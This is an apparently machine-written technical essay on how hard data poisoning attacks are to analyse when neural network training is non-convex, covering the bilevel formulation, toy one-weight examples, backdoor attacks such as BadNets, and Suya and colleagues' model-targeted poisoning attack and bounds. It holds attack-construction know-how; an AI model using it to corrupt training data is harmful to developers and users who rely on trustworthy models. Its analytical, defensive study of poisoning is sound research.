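# Why the difficulty of poisoning neural networks is hard to analyse when training is non-convex

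## Data poisoning and what changes when training is not convex

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model serves the attacker's purpose. The attacker may add examples or alter existing ones. Attackers have many opportunities because developers scrape much of their data from the web or accept it from users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2008 another group attacked a spam filter with spam messages that contained long sequences of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages blocked more legitimate mail.

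One way to measure a model's resistance to poisoning is to find how much poison an attack needs. This amount is usually given as the poisoning ratio ε, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Some papers divide by the size of the whole set instead, so ten poisoned examples added to a hundred clean ones give 9.1% rather than 10%. For a linear classifier, one can often calculate the amount needed, because training on a given dataset has a single outcome. But two training runs of a neural network on the same data can end with different parameters, so an attack that works in one run may fail in the next.

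### The attacker's goals and the bilevel problem

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's accuracy on all inputs. NIST calls it an availability attack, since a badly degraded model is of no use to anyone. The drop in accuracy also makes it fairly easy to notice. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one chosen test example, or a few, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Researchers mostly study it in the "clean-label" setting, where the attacker can modify images or texts but has no control over their labels. (With control of the labels, the attacker could simply insert several mislabelled copies of the target.)

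Subpopulation attacks cause errors on a whole group of inputs, such as all records that share certain features. The amount of poison they need grows with the size of the group. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger. BadNets introduced the first backdoor attack in 2017 by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor attacker has to alter inputs at test time to add the trigger, as well as altering the training data.

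All of these goals fit one mathematical form. Write D_tr for the clean training data, D_p for the poison, D_v for a separate set of examples on which the attacker measures success, and L(D, w) for the loss (the measure of error) of a model with weights w on data D. For the indiscriminate case, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, state the problem as follows:

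maximise L(D_v, w\*) over D_p, where w\* ∈ argmin over w of L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w), and |D_p| = ε|D_tr|.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. In the inner problem, the victim trains the model by finding the weights w\* with the lowest loss on the clean data and poison together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison so that those weights do badly on D_v. The attacker moves first, so they have to predict what training will do.

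Other attack goals change only the outer objective. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) formulates a targeted attack as minimising the sum of two losses. The first is the loss on ordinary examples, which keeps the model accurate and the attack hidden. The second is the loss on the target examples with the labels the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the target examples also contain the trigger.

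The poison affects the attacker's objective only through w\*. To improve the poison in small steps, the attacker therefore needs the hypergradient, the derivative of the objective with respect to the training data. By the chain rule, this is the derivative of the objective with respect to w\* times the derivative of w\* with respect to D_p. The first factor is easy to compute, but the second requires knowing how the result of an entire training run would change if the data were slightly different.

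Early attacks on classical models avoided the difficulty. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that these attacks required an inner problem that the attacker could solve exactly, which is infeasible for neural networks. A later survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), describes the same procedure with the inner optimisation reaching "a local minimum" before the attacker updates the poison. The procedure therefore uses whatever weights training reaches, even though the formula is defined in terms of the weights with the lowest possible loss.

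Non-convex training makes a failed attack harder to interpret. A weak result against a network may mean that the network resists poisoning, or equally that the attacker solved the wrong inner problem or solved the right one badly. Lu and colleagues observed that the indiscriminate attacks of the time were most effective on convex models and less so on deep networks, either because the attacks depended on convexity or because they required too much computation. Cinà and colleagues wrote in the same year that it remained unclear whether such attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practice.

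### Convex training has one outcome

A loss f is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, f(λw + (1−λ)v) ≤ λf(w) + (1−λ)f(v) for all weights w and v and all λ between 0 and 1. It is strongly convex if it also rises above each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola:

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖v − w‖², for some fixed μ > 0.

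The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that a convex loss has no minimisers, exactly one, or infinitely many, where a minimiser is a set of weights at which the loss is lowest. If there are two, every point on the line between them is also a minimiser, so the graph is flat between them. Strong convexity rules out such flat stretches, leaving exactly one minimiser.

Training normally uses some form of gradient descent, which starts from weights w₀ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss f falls fastest: w_{k+1} = w_k − h∇f(w_k), where h is the step size. Suppose that f is strongly convex with constant μ, and that its gradients at any two points differ by at most M times the distance between them. With h = 1/M, each step multiplies the squared distance to the minimiser by at most 1 − μ/M. For gradient flow, the idealised version with infinitely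 small steps, *A New Complexity Result for Strongly Convex Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). In both cases, training converges to the same minimiser wherever it starts, and the starting point affects only how long this takes.

Practical training also involves random choices, fixed by a number called the random seed, which determine the initial weights and the order in which examples arrive in small batches. On a strongly convex loss, these choices have little effect on the final weights. With a constant step size the weights end up hovering near the minimiser, and with a shrinking step size they settle on it. A convex loss with a flat floor is slightly harder to analyse, because the initial weights can determine where on the floor training stops, and the difference may matter to the attacker. Adding a penalty proportional to ‖w‖²,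 a common practice with linear classifiers, makes such a loss strongly convex.

A model with a single weight shows what this means for poisoning. Let the average loss on the clean data be (w−1)²/2, so that clean training gives w = 1, and let the attacker's aim be to make w negative. Each poisoned example contributes a loss of u·w, which pushes w to the left with constant force u. (The hinge loss of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, has this shape for an example on the wrong side of the margin, and there u reflects how large a feature value the attacker can insert.) Adding up all the losses and dividing by the number of clean examples gives

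(w−1)²/2 + εu·w, with gradient w − 1 + εu.

The gradient is zero only at w\* = 1 − εu. Gradient flow from any start w₀ follows w(t) = w\* + (w₀ − w\*)e^(−t), which converges to w\*. With u = 10 and ε = 2%, every run ends at 0.8, whether it starts at 5 or −5. At ε = 10% the minimiser reaches zero, and any further poison makes it negative. The hypergradient dw\*/dε is −u at every ε, so an attacker could measure it on clean data and predict the 10% threshold exactly.

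### The same poison on a loss with two minima

When the loss is not convex, gradient descent can stop in more places. A stationary point is a set of weights at which the gradient is zero. It may be a maximum, a saddle point, or a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at any nearby point but not necessarily the lowest overall. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting weights from which training reaches that minimum.

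We now replace the clean loss with (w²−1)²/4 and keep the same poisons. This loss has two minima, at −1 and +1, both with loss zero, separated by a hill of height 1/4 at w = 0. Without poison, each run ends at the minimum on the side of zero where it starts. With poison, the gradient becomes w³ − w + εu.

For any positive w, the poisoned loss is lower at −w than at w by 2εu·w, so the global minimum is at a negative w however small ε is. Someone who read the bilevel problem literally, with w\* as the true minimiser, would conclude that a single poisoned example is enough to make w negative.

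Gradient flow gives a different result. When εu = 0.2, for example with ε = 2% and u = 10, the equation w³ − w + 0.2 = 0 has three solutions: a minimum at about −1.088, a local maximum at about 0.209, and a second minimum at about 0.879. A run that starts anywhere above 0.209 converges to 0.879, where the loss is about 0.19, even though the loss at the left minimum is about −0.21. Gradient flow uses only the slope at the current point, so the lower minimum has no effect on the run.

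The share of runs that the attacker wins depends on where runs start. If w₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half of all runs end on the left without any poison. At ε = 2%, runs end on the left when w₀ is below 0.209, which happens about 58% of the time. So this much poison is enough to make the left minimum the global one, but it changes the result of only about one run in twelve.

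As the poison increases, the hill's height above the right minimum shrinks and its top moves towards that minimum. The top and the minimum meet at w = 1/√3, about 0.577, when εu = 2/(3√3), about 0.385. With u = 10, this happens at ε = 3.85%. Beyond this value the right minimum no longer exists, and every run ends on the left. The table shows both losses as the poison increases.

| ε (with u = 10) | Convex loss: minimiser | Two-minima loss: left minimum | Top of the hill | Right minimum | Share of runs ending on the left |
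|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.9 | −1.047 | 0.101 | 0.946 | 54% |
| 2% | 0.8 | −1.088 | 0.209 | 0.879 | 58% |
| 3% | 0.7 | −1.125 | 0.339 | 0.786 | 63% |
| 4% | 0.6 | −1.160 | none | none | 100% |

The last column does not show that the share jumps from about 72% to 100% as ε passes 3.85%. An attacker who works from the hypergradient cannot foresee this jump, because the hypergradient describes only how a minimum moves, and the attack succeeds when that minimum vanishes. On clean data, the right-hand minimum moves by −u/2 for each unit of ε. Extrapolating linearly from that rate suggests that w will turn negative at ε = 20%, more than five times the true figure.

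For the convex loss, making w negative therefore takes more than 10% poison. For the loss with two minima, there are at least three answers, because the attacker's problem can be formally stated in different ways. If only the global minimum matters, any amount of poison is enough. If the attack must work for every seed, it takes more than 3.85%. For a typical seed, the amount depends on the success rate the attacker will accept. Succeeding in 60% of runs takes an ε of about 2.4%, and 70% takes about 3.8%, but no amount gives exactly 90%, because the success rate jumps past it. If the attacker knows the seed, the threshold depends on the starting point. It is about 2.7% for a start at 0.3 and zero for a start at −0.3.

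The finding that the answers differ carries over beyond this example, but some of the example's other features come from its symmetry. If the right minimum had been deeper, the poison would have had to make up the difference before the global minimum changed sides. The comparison of 3.85% with 10% also does not show that non-convex models are more fragile, since a higher hill would have raised the 3.85% figure.

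### Whether real networks behave like this

The attacker's difficulty arises whenever training can have several outcomes, even if none of them is bad. In the example with two dips, the two clean minima were equally good. That curve may be a poor guide to a network with millions of weights, but some wide networks also have several good outcomes. For a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves, under some conditions on the data and the network, that gradient descent from a random start very probably drives the training loss to zero. Training on a non-convex loss therefore need not get stuck at a poor local minimum. The same theorem shows that the weights stay close to where they began, so different seeds still lead to different minimisers.

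Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *The Butterfly Effect*. They treat training as a map from the initial weights and a list of random factors (batch order, random changes to the images, hardware effects) to the final weights. To isolate the effect of the starting point, they trained two copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with identical random factors, but slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then measured the loss barrier between the two results, which is the largest amount by which training loss on the straight line between the two sets of final weights exceeds a steady change from the loss at one end to the loss at the other. In the one-weight example, the barrier between −1 and +1 on clean data is 1/4.

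Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through, so the basin a network ends up in is decided very early. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, which Kwok and colleagues take as a sign that the two networks compute different functions.

One of their perturbations amounts to an extra training step on a randomly drawn batch of ordinary data. This matters for poisoning experiments because adding any example to a training set, harmful or not, changes the early gradients and could by itself send a run to another basin. Comparing one clean run with one poisoned run, even on the same seed, therefore mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of making any change at all.

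Kwok and colleagues define a basin by straight paths of low loss, but other work suggests that curved paths of low loss connect most or all minima. These curved paths do little to help an attacker, because two networks on the same path can still give different outputs for the target. A more important limit on the evidence is that networks being fine-tuned, meaning trained further after training on other data, were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random initial weights. An attacker who poisons only the fine-tuning data may therefore be closer to the convex case. In some language models, however, longer pre-training made fine-tuning less stable.

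The results of poisoning experiments also depend on the seed. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested a targeted attack in which 500 poisoned pictures of dogs were meant to make an image classifier misclassify one particular bird. It generated six sets of poison from different seeds and trained 300 victim networks on each. About half of the networks misclassified the bird. The six distributions of the attacker's loss overlapped almost perfectly, so the success rate was steady across sets of poison even though the outcome of any single run was hard to predict.

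## Linear classifiers, where the difficulty of an attack can be calculated

The random seed hardly matters when training a regularised linear classifier. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) ran each of their attacks on linear models four times, and in most cases all four runs produced exactly the same number of test errors. An attacker can therefore measure the effect of a set of poisoned examples on such a model by training one copy.

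### The attacker's search is still hard

Finding good poison remains difficult even when training is convex. The one-weight convex model from the previous section, where training always gives w\* = 1 − εu, shows why. Suppose ε is 2%, u can be anything between −5 and 10, and the attacker wants to make the clean loss (w−1)²/2 as high as possible. After training, the clean loss is (εu)²/2, which is zero at u = 0 and rises on both sides. An attacker who starts at u = −1 and improves the poison in small steps ends at u = −5, where the clean loss is 0.005, a quarter of the 0.02 it would reach at u = 10.

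The local maximum is in the attacker's search. The victim's training still has only one outcome, so the attacker can restart from other values of u, retrain once for each result and keep the best. With thousands of features per example, this takes a lot of computation. Many early attacks on linear models improved the poison in small steps, and Suya and colleagues note that such attacks often get stuck at bad local optima.

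An attacker can get around this by first choosing the weights that training should produce. At the minimum of a smooth convex loss the gradient is zero, so the attacker can look for poison whose gradient cancels that of the clean data at the chosen weights. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, uses this method. The search for poison is then convex for a support vector machine (SVM), but highly non-convex for logistic regression, another linear classifier, even though its training is convex.

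In one test, Suya and colleagues tried to make a logistic regression model misclassify a whole group of people in Adult, a set of census records labelled by income. The model still classified 95.8% of the group correctly after the KKT attack, but only 0.5% after their own attack, which used the same target and the same number of poisoned examples.

### Reaching a chosen model one example at a time

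This attack also starts from target parameters, written w_p below. To find them, the attacker takes training examples that the clean model fits badly, flips their labels, adds several copies to the clean data and trains on the result. The flipped examples already work as an attack, but the new attack needs fewer examples. On MNIST 1–7, a set of images of handwritten ones and sevens, label flipping needed 10,825 examples to raise an SVM's error to about 15%, while the new attack needed 6,192.

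The attacker knows the clean data and the training procedure, and can add examples with any label and any permitted features. Write ℓ(w; x, y) for the loss of weights w on an example with features x and label y. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Train on the clean data and the poison so far, which gives weights w_t.
2. Among all permitted examples, find the one for which ℓ(w_t; x, y) − ℓ(w_p; x, y) is largest.
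3. Add this example to the poison and return to step 1.

The target fits each new example much better than the current model does, so adding the example raises the current model's total training loss more than the target's. The largest difference found in step 2 also measures how far the current model still is from the target. When this difference is small, the current model does not do much worse than the target on any permitted example. For the hinge loss used by SVMs, a small difference also means that the two sets of weights are close, provided that the attacker can choose features freely enough.

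The convergence theorem bounds the smallest gap that the attack reaches in T rounds:

gap ≤ [α(T) + L(D_tr, w_p) − L(D_tr, w_c)] / (γT).

Here w_c are the weights from clean training, and L is the total loss on the clean data, including the regularisation penalty. The positive constant γ depends on the target and the penalty. The remaining term, α(T), comes from online learning theory, in which a player chooses a model in each round, then sees that round's loss function and incurs the model's loss. The player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have incurred, and α(T) is an upper bound on this regret.

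To apply this theory, let the first loss be the total loss on the clean data, and each later one the loss on the next poisoned example. Suppose the player always announces the model with the lowest total loss so far, a strategy called "follow the leader". The announced models are then those from step 1, and the player's total loss can exceed that of w_p by at most α(T). Step 2 picks each example to maximize how much the player's loss exceeds that of w_p. Apart from the penalty, which γ accounts for, this excess is the gap in each round. The T gaps therefore add up to at most α(T) plus the target's extra loss on the clean data, and the smallest gap is no larger than their average.

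Strong convexity keeps the regret low. After t rounds, one more example moves the minimum by a distance of order 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like log T. The bound on the gap is therefore of order log T / T. Increasing the number of poisoned examples from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces this bound by a factor of about 7.5.

The proof works with an average, so it guarantees a small gap for the best of the T models, which may not be the last. The theorem also allows T to grow without limit while the clean set stays the same size, so the poison could outnumber the clean data before the gap becomes small.

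The formula shows which targets need fewer poisoned examples, since the bound is smaller for a target with a lower loss on the clean data. To test this, Suya and colleagues compared two SVM targets on MNIST 1–7, each with an error of about 16%. The target with a total clean loss of 5,428 took 6,762 poisoned examples to approach, while the one with a total clean loss of 4,642 took 3,206.

### A lower bound on the number of poisoned examples

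The second theorem gives a minimum number of poisoned examples for producing exactly the weights w_p. If each example's loss includes its share of the penalty, the bound is

|D_p| ≥ [L(D_tr, w_p) − L(D_tr, w)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(w; x, y) − ℓ(w_p; x, y)], for every w.

Suppose some weights w fit the clean data better than the target w_p. The numerator is how much higher the loss of w_p is than that of w on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned example can reduce this gap. With too few poisoned examples to close the gap, w still has a lower total loss than w_p, so training that finds the lowest loss cannot end at w_p. Every such w gives a valid bound, and the highest bound is the most informative. Suya and colleagues compute the bound using each intermediate model in the attack as w.

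This argument does not use convexity. It only assumes that the victim reaches the global minimum, which training a neural network does not guarantee. For example, tilting the two-minimum loss from the previous section slightly to the right gives (w²−1)²/4 − w/10. The right minimum, at about 1.047, is now lower than the left one, at about −0.946. If the attacker wants −0.946 and each poisoned example again adds a loss of 10w, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 1% poison. Yet any run that starts below −0.101 ends at −0.946 with no poison. If starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens in 46% of runs.

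Convexity gives the logarithmic regret and lets the attacker carry out step 1 exactly. It does not ensure that step 2 can be solved exactly, because the difference between two convex losses can have more than one peak. For an SVM, this difference is piecewise linear, so a solver can find the exact maximum by checking one piece at a time.

For logistic regression, Suya and colleagues had to search for the maximum by gradient steps from random starts. Their convergence result still holds if the search always comes within a fixed factor of the true maximum, but their lower bound does not, because underestimating the denominator makes the bound too high. They therefore report lower bounds only for SVMs, and a threshold for logistic regression came later, with a method called gradient canceling. They also tried the attack on a small neural network, where their guarantees do not hold.

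The table compares the number of poisoned examples the attack used on SVMs with the lower bound for the model it produced. Dogfish has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, represented by features from a pretrained network.

| Dataset | Attacker's aim | Poisoned examples used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Misclassify group 1 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Adult | Misclassify group 2 | 2,097 | 1,831 |
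| Adult | Misclassify group 3 | 2,163 | 1,863 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 10% error | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish | 20% error | 89 | 45 |
| Dogfish | 30% error | 169 | 83 |

On the Adult dataset, the attack used 12% to 16% more poisoning examples than the calculated lower bound, so no other attack could produce the same models with far fewer. On Dogfish it used about twice the lower bound, so either a better attack exists or the bound is loose. Suya and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the bound peaked in the middle of each run and more rounds did not raise it. But they calculated the bound using only the models that the attack produced along the way, and other models might give a higher one.

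The bound also applies to only one target model, and the attacker may accept another. On MNIST 1–7, reaching the model in the 15% row takes at least 4,904 examples. The target described above that needs fewer examples has a similar error, and the attack came close to it with 3,206.

### The best possible attack

Finding the most damage any attacker could do with a given amount of poison means finding the worst case over all poison sets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took up this problem in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* after testing four leading attacks on several datasets. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but results varied greatly between datasets. With 3% poison, the best attack raised an SVM's error by less than 4 percentage points on some datasets and by more than 30 on others. Either some datasets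 resist all poisoning, or the known attacks are poor at exploiting them.

They define an optimal attack as a solution to the bilevel problem from the previous section, with the attacker's objective being the risk, or the probability of misclassifying a fresh clean example. The attacker may use less poison than ε allows, but every poisoned example must come from a set C of permitted examples, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A second definition replaces the clean dataset and the poison with probability distributions, which are easier to analyse. Theorem 4.3 of the paper shows that, with enough clean data, the worst-case risks under the two definitions very likely differ by at most 2ρ√(η/b).

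In this expression, η limits how much the average loss on a sample can differ from the average over the whole distribution, for all models at once. A model with the lowest loss on the sample therefore has an average loss on the distribution within 2η of the lowest possible. If the loss is strongly convex with constant b, it rises by at least (b/2)d² at a distance d from the minimiser. The weights that minimise the loss on the sample are therefore at most 2√(η/b) from those that minimise it on the distribution. The last factor, ρ, limits how fast the risk can change as the weights change.

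Without strong convexity, nearly equal losses do not imply nearly equal weights. In the untilted example with two minima, −1 and +1 are 2 apart but have the same clean loss, so small random variation in the sample could decide which is lower. For a network, the definition would also have to specify which training outcome it refers to.

A further theorem shows that, under mild conditions, the worst-case risk never falls as the attacker is allowed more poison, because the attacker can choose the extra examples so that they don't move the minimum. On Enron, a set of emails for training spam filters, several existing attacks did worse with more poison, so they cannot have been optimal.

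Suya and colleagues work out the optimal attack exactly for one simple case. Each input is a single number x, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with means γ₁ < γ₂ and standard deviation σ. The classifier predicts the sign of wx + b, where w is either 1 or −1. Training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(wx + b)), and the attacker can insert any x between −u and u with either label. If u is large enough, an optimal attack needs at most two distinct examples, x = −u with the positive label and x = u with the negative label.

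If the attacker can change w from 1 to −1, the classifier gets most inputs wrong, and the risk is Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise the attack shifts the decision boundary by some distance s, and the risk is

½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s)/2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s)/2σ).

The shift is limited because each poisoned example contributes a gradient of magnitude at most 1 with respect to b, however extreme its value. The boundary moves until the clean data contribute an opposing gradient of magnitude ε.

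For example, suppose the means are −2 and 2, σ is 1, and ε is 3%. The clean error is 2.28%. If w stays at 1, the largest possible shift is about 0.12, which raises the error only to 2.36%. Changing w to −1 raises the average clean loss by about 2.92, so this change becomes possible once the poison's contribution, 0.03(1 + u), is at least that large. This happens when u reaches about 96, and the error then jumps to 97.7%.

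This jump resembles the one in the loss with two minima and has a similar cause. Allowing only two values of w splits the classifiers into two families with none in between. When Suya and colleagues let w take any value in simulations, the error rose gradually with u.

For general data they prove an upper bound instead:

Risk ≤ (average clean loss of the clean model) + ε × (loss at a margin violation equal to Size).

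Size is the width of the permitted set along the clean model's weights w_c, measured as the largest value of w_c·x minus the smallest. For the hinge loss without a penalty, the second term is ε(1 + Size).

The proof is short. The poisoned model's error is at most its average loss on clean data, and adding ε times its loss on the poison cannot lower the total. Training minimises this total, so the clean model's total is at least as high. On any permitted example, the clean model's loss is at most the loss in the second term. Like the proof of the lower bound on the number of examples, this one depends on the victim reaching the global minimum.

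Even for linear classifiers, the exact worst case on real data is still unknown. With 3% poison, a refined version of the bound limits an SVM's error to about 20.1% on MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% on Dogfish, while the best known attacks reach 3.6% and 8.7%. Part of the difference arises because the hinge loss, which is used in place of the error, can be much larger than the error itself.

### Why some datasets resist poisoning

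The theory suggests two measures of a dataset's resistance to poisoning, Sep/SD and Sep/Size, both calculated after projecting the data onto w_c. Sep is the distance between the two class means along that direction, SD is the standard deviation within the classes, and Size is the width of the region where the attacker can place examples. When Sep/SD is high, few examples lie near the decision boundary, so moving it slightly causes few errors. When Sep/Size is high, the attacker has little room to insert extreme examples. The table gives the results of Suya and colleagues for SVMs with 3% poison.

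| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The three most resistant datasets have the highest values of both measures, and the two Enron datasets have by far the lowest. Clean error is a poor guide to resistance. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails nearest the boundary, which almost eliminates the clean error but doesn't make the dataset any harder to poison.

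The Adult and Dogfish rows need some caution. The table's measures use only test examples that the clean model classified correctly, on the grounds that the increase in error counts new mistakes. If all test examples are included, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, not far above Enron's, even though Adult resists poisoning well. On Dogfish, the attacks overfitted to the small test set, which the attacker was allowed to see. In one comparison at 3% poison, the error was 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images.

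An experiment on MNIST 1–7 gives some evidence that Size has a causal effect. Suya and colleagues let the poisoned images have pixel values up to 10 instead of 1. Real images cannot have such values, but the change left the clean data unaltered. Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and poisoning raised the error by 15.6 points instead of 2.4. They could not vary Sep/SD separately, because changing the clean data also changed Sep/Size.

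### Applying the measures to neural networks

The last layer of a neural network can be treated as a linear classifier of the features that the earlier layers extract from an image. If the earlier layers are frozen, training the last layer is a convex problem. Suya and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With features from deeper or longer-trained networks, Sep/SD and Sep/Size both rose and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between each measure and the increase in error was −0.98. When they left trucks and ships out of the data used to train the earlier layers, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

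They then tested the measures on networks in which every layer learns from the poisoned data. They computed the features with a network trained on clean data and took the damage figures from attacks published by Lu, Kamath and Yu, all with 3% poison. For similar simple convolutional networks, the measures ranked the datasets correctly by vulnerability. MNIST with all ten digits had a Sep/SD of 4.58 and a Sep/Size of 0.10, and its error rose by 1.1 points. CIFAR-10 had values of 0.24 and 0.01, and its error rose by 4.3 points.

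The measures ranked the datasets in the wrong order when the architectures differed. With ResNet-18, a deeper network, CIFAR-10 had a Sep/SD of 6.36 and a Sep/Size of 0.24, so it should have been harder to poison than MNIST on the simple network. But a stronger attack raised its error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for MNIST. One possible reason is that poison changes the features during training, while the measures are calculated from the features of a clean network. The known attacks may also be further from optimal on one network than on the other, and then the measured damage would not show which is easier to poison.

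## The same attack on a small neural network, with the random seed known and unknown

In an appendix to *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya and colleagues tried their attack on a neural network. Their convergence theorem does not cover this case, but they thought choosing poisoned examples one at a time might still work. The victim model was a three-layer perceptron, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. It learned to tell ones from sevens in the MNIST 1–7 dataset, and the attacker wanted it to classify ones as sevens.

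For comparison, they used random label flipping, which relabels random images of ones as sevens. Every published attack on deep networks for which they could obtain code targeted a single test image, so none was suited to attacking a whole class.

### Label flipping varies from run to run

Neither attack worked when applied directly. To find out why, Suya and colleagues repeated label flipping at a poisoning ratio of 0.5, varying one source of randomness at a time and running each setting four times. Even with the same initial weights and batch size, the error on ones varied widely because the order of the batches still differed between runs. Changing only the initial weights also had a large effect.

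The ratio of 0.5 may account for part of this. About half of the 13,007 training images are ones, so this ratio adds roughly as many ones labelled "seven" as there are correctly labelled ones. The training loss then favours giving each label a probability near 50% on a typical image of a one, so a small change in training can move many of these images across the decision boundary together. Results at a much lower ratio would probably have been steadier.

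### A failure with the seed fixed

Suya and colleagues then removed the randomness from training. They trained on the whole dataset as a single batch, so there was no batch order to vary, and used the same initial weights every time they retrained the model during the attack. The target parameters came from a label-flipping attack that also started from these weights, so at least one poisoned dataset was certain to produce those parameters.

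The attack still failed. It tries to close the largest loss difference between the current model and the target. That difference dropped sharply in the first few rounds and seemed to converge, but accuracy on ones fell by less than 2%, even at a ratio of 0.55. The seed was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the failure. Suya and colleagues did not know the cause, but suspected a mismatch between the attacker's goal and the loss function.

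If the loss difference is close to zero on every permitted example, a model and the target model can make opposite predictions only where both are nearly undecided. The loss here was cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Suppose an image of a one is labelled "seven". A model that classifies it as a one gives "seven" a probability below 50%, so its loss is above ln 2, or about 0.69. A target model that classifies it as a seven has a loss below 0.69. If the two probabilities are 10% and 90%, the losses differ by about 2.2, but if they are 49% and 51%, the difference is only 0.04. Label flipping with balanced labels could well produce a target model that is this undecided.

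The search for poison may also have missed the useful examples. For a support vector machine, a solver can find exactly which permitted example has the largest loss difference. For a network, the difference can have many peaks, and a search through pixel values may stop at an image that looks nothing like a digit. Training on such an image still shifts a linear classifier's decisions on real digits, because it applies the same weights to every input, but a network can learn to handle strange images separately.

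### Restricting the poison to real images

The attack succeeded once Suya and colleagues limited it to a fixed list of candidates. They split the dataset into two halves with the same proportions of each digit, trained on one half and took the candidates from the other. The candidates were all images from the target class with the wrong label. The appendix describes them as sevens labelled "one", which is probably a mistake because the stated goal requires the reverse. In each round, the attack checked every candidate and added the one with the largest loss difference.

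With the initial weights known, both the loss difference and the distance between the two sets of weights now fell smoothly to zero. The attack far outperformed label flipping, and the results were consistent across several seeds. Adding up to ten copies of the chosen image per round worked about as well as adding one and cut the running time by nearly 90%.

If the candidates were mislabelled images, the restricted attack and label flipping used the same kind of poison, and the restricted attack did better because it chose which images to use. It is less clear why it worked when the unrestricted attack had failed. The restriction made the search exact, since the attack could check every candidate, and it also kept the poison similar to the images the attacker cared about. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

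The same modifications were not enough for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Their loss difference converged smoothly but their accuracy was erratic from round to round, so a shrinking loss difference was again a poor predictor of the attacker's success.

### When the attacker does not know the initial weights

Suya and colleagues also tested the poison on victims whose initial weights the attacker did not know, using ten seeds per experiment. The attack was weaker and its results varied widely, but it still consistently beat label flipping. Some initial weights made the network more likely to misclassify ones, so these victims took less poison to corrupt.

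The error bars in this test show the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. With ten runs, the standard deviation of individual runs is about three times as large. Suya and colleagues relaxed only one of their simplifying assumptions, so the victim still trained on the whole dataset as one batch. Training on small batches in random order would add another source of variation.

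The test does isolate one effect of the seed, which is how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker prepares poison for one set of initial weights and the victim starts from another. An attacker who knew the seed could avoid this drop, but would still have to solve the search problem that made the earlier version fail. Suya's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks*, went on to study mainly how the data distribution affects the difficulty of an attack.

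### Why the same data give different networks

Several random factors differ between ordinary training runs. Besides the initial weights and the order of the data, many training programs randomly change the images, for example by flipping or cropping them, which is called data augmentation. The hardware also adds variation, because graphics processors do many additions in parallel and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on their order.

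Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 a hundred times for each of these sources, varying that source and holding the others fixed. To control the hardware effect, they switched the numerical library cuDNN between its normal mode and a slower mode that always gives the same result. The effects of the sources were almost identical, although the researchers had expected some to matter more than others. Whichever source they varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and two runs gave different predictions on about 10.6% of test images. These figures changed little when they varied all the sources at once.

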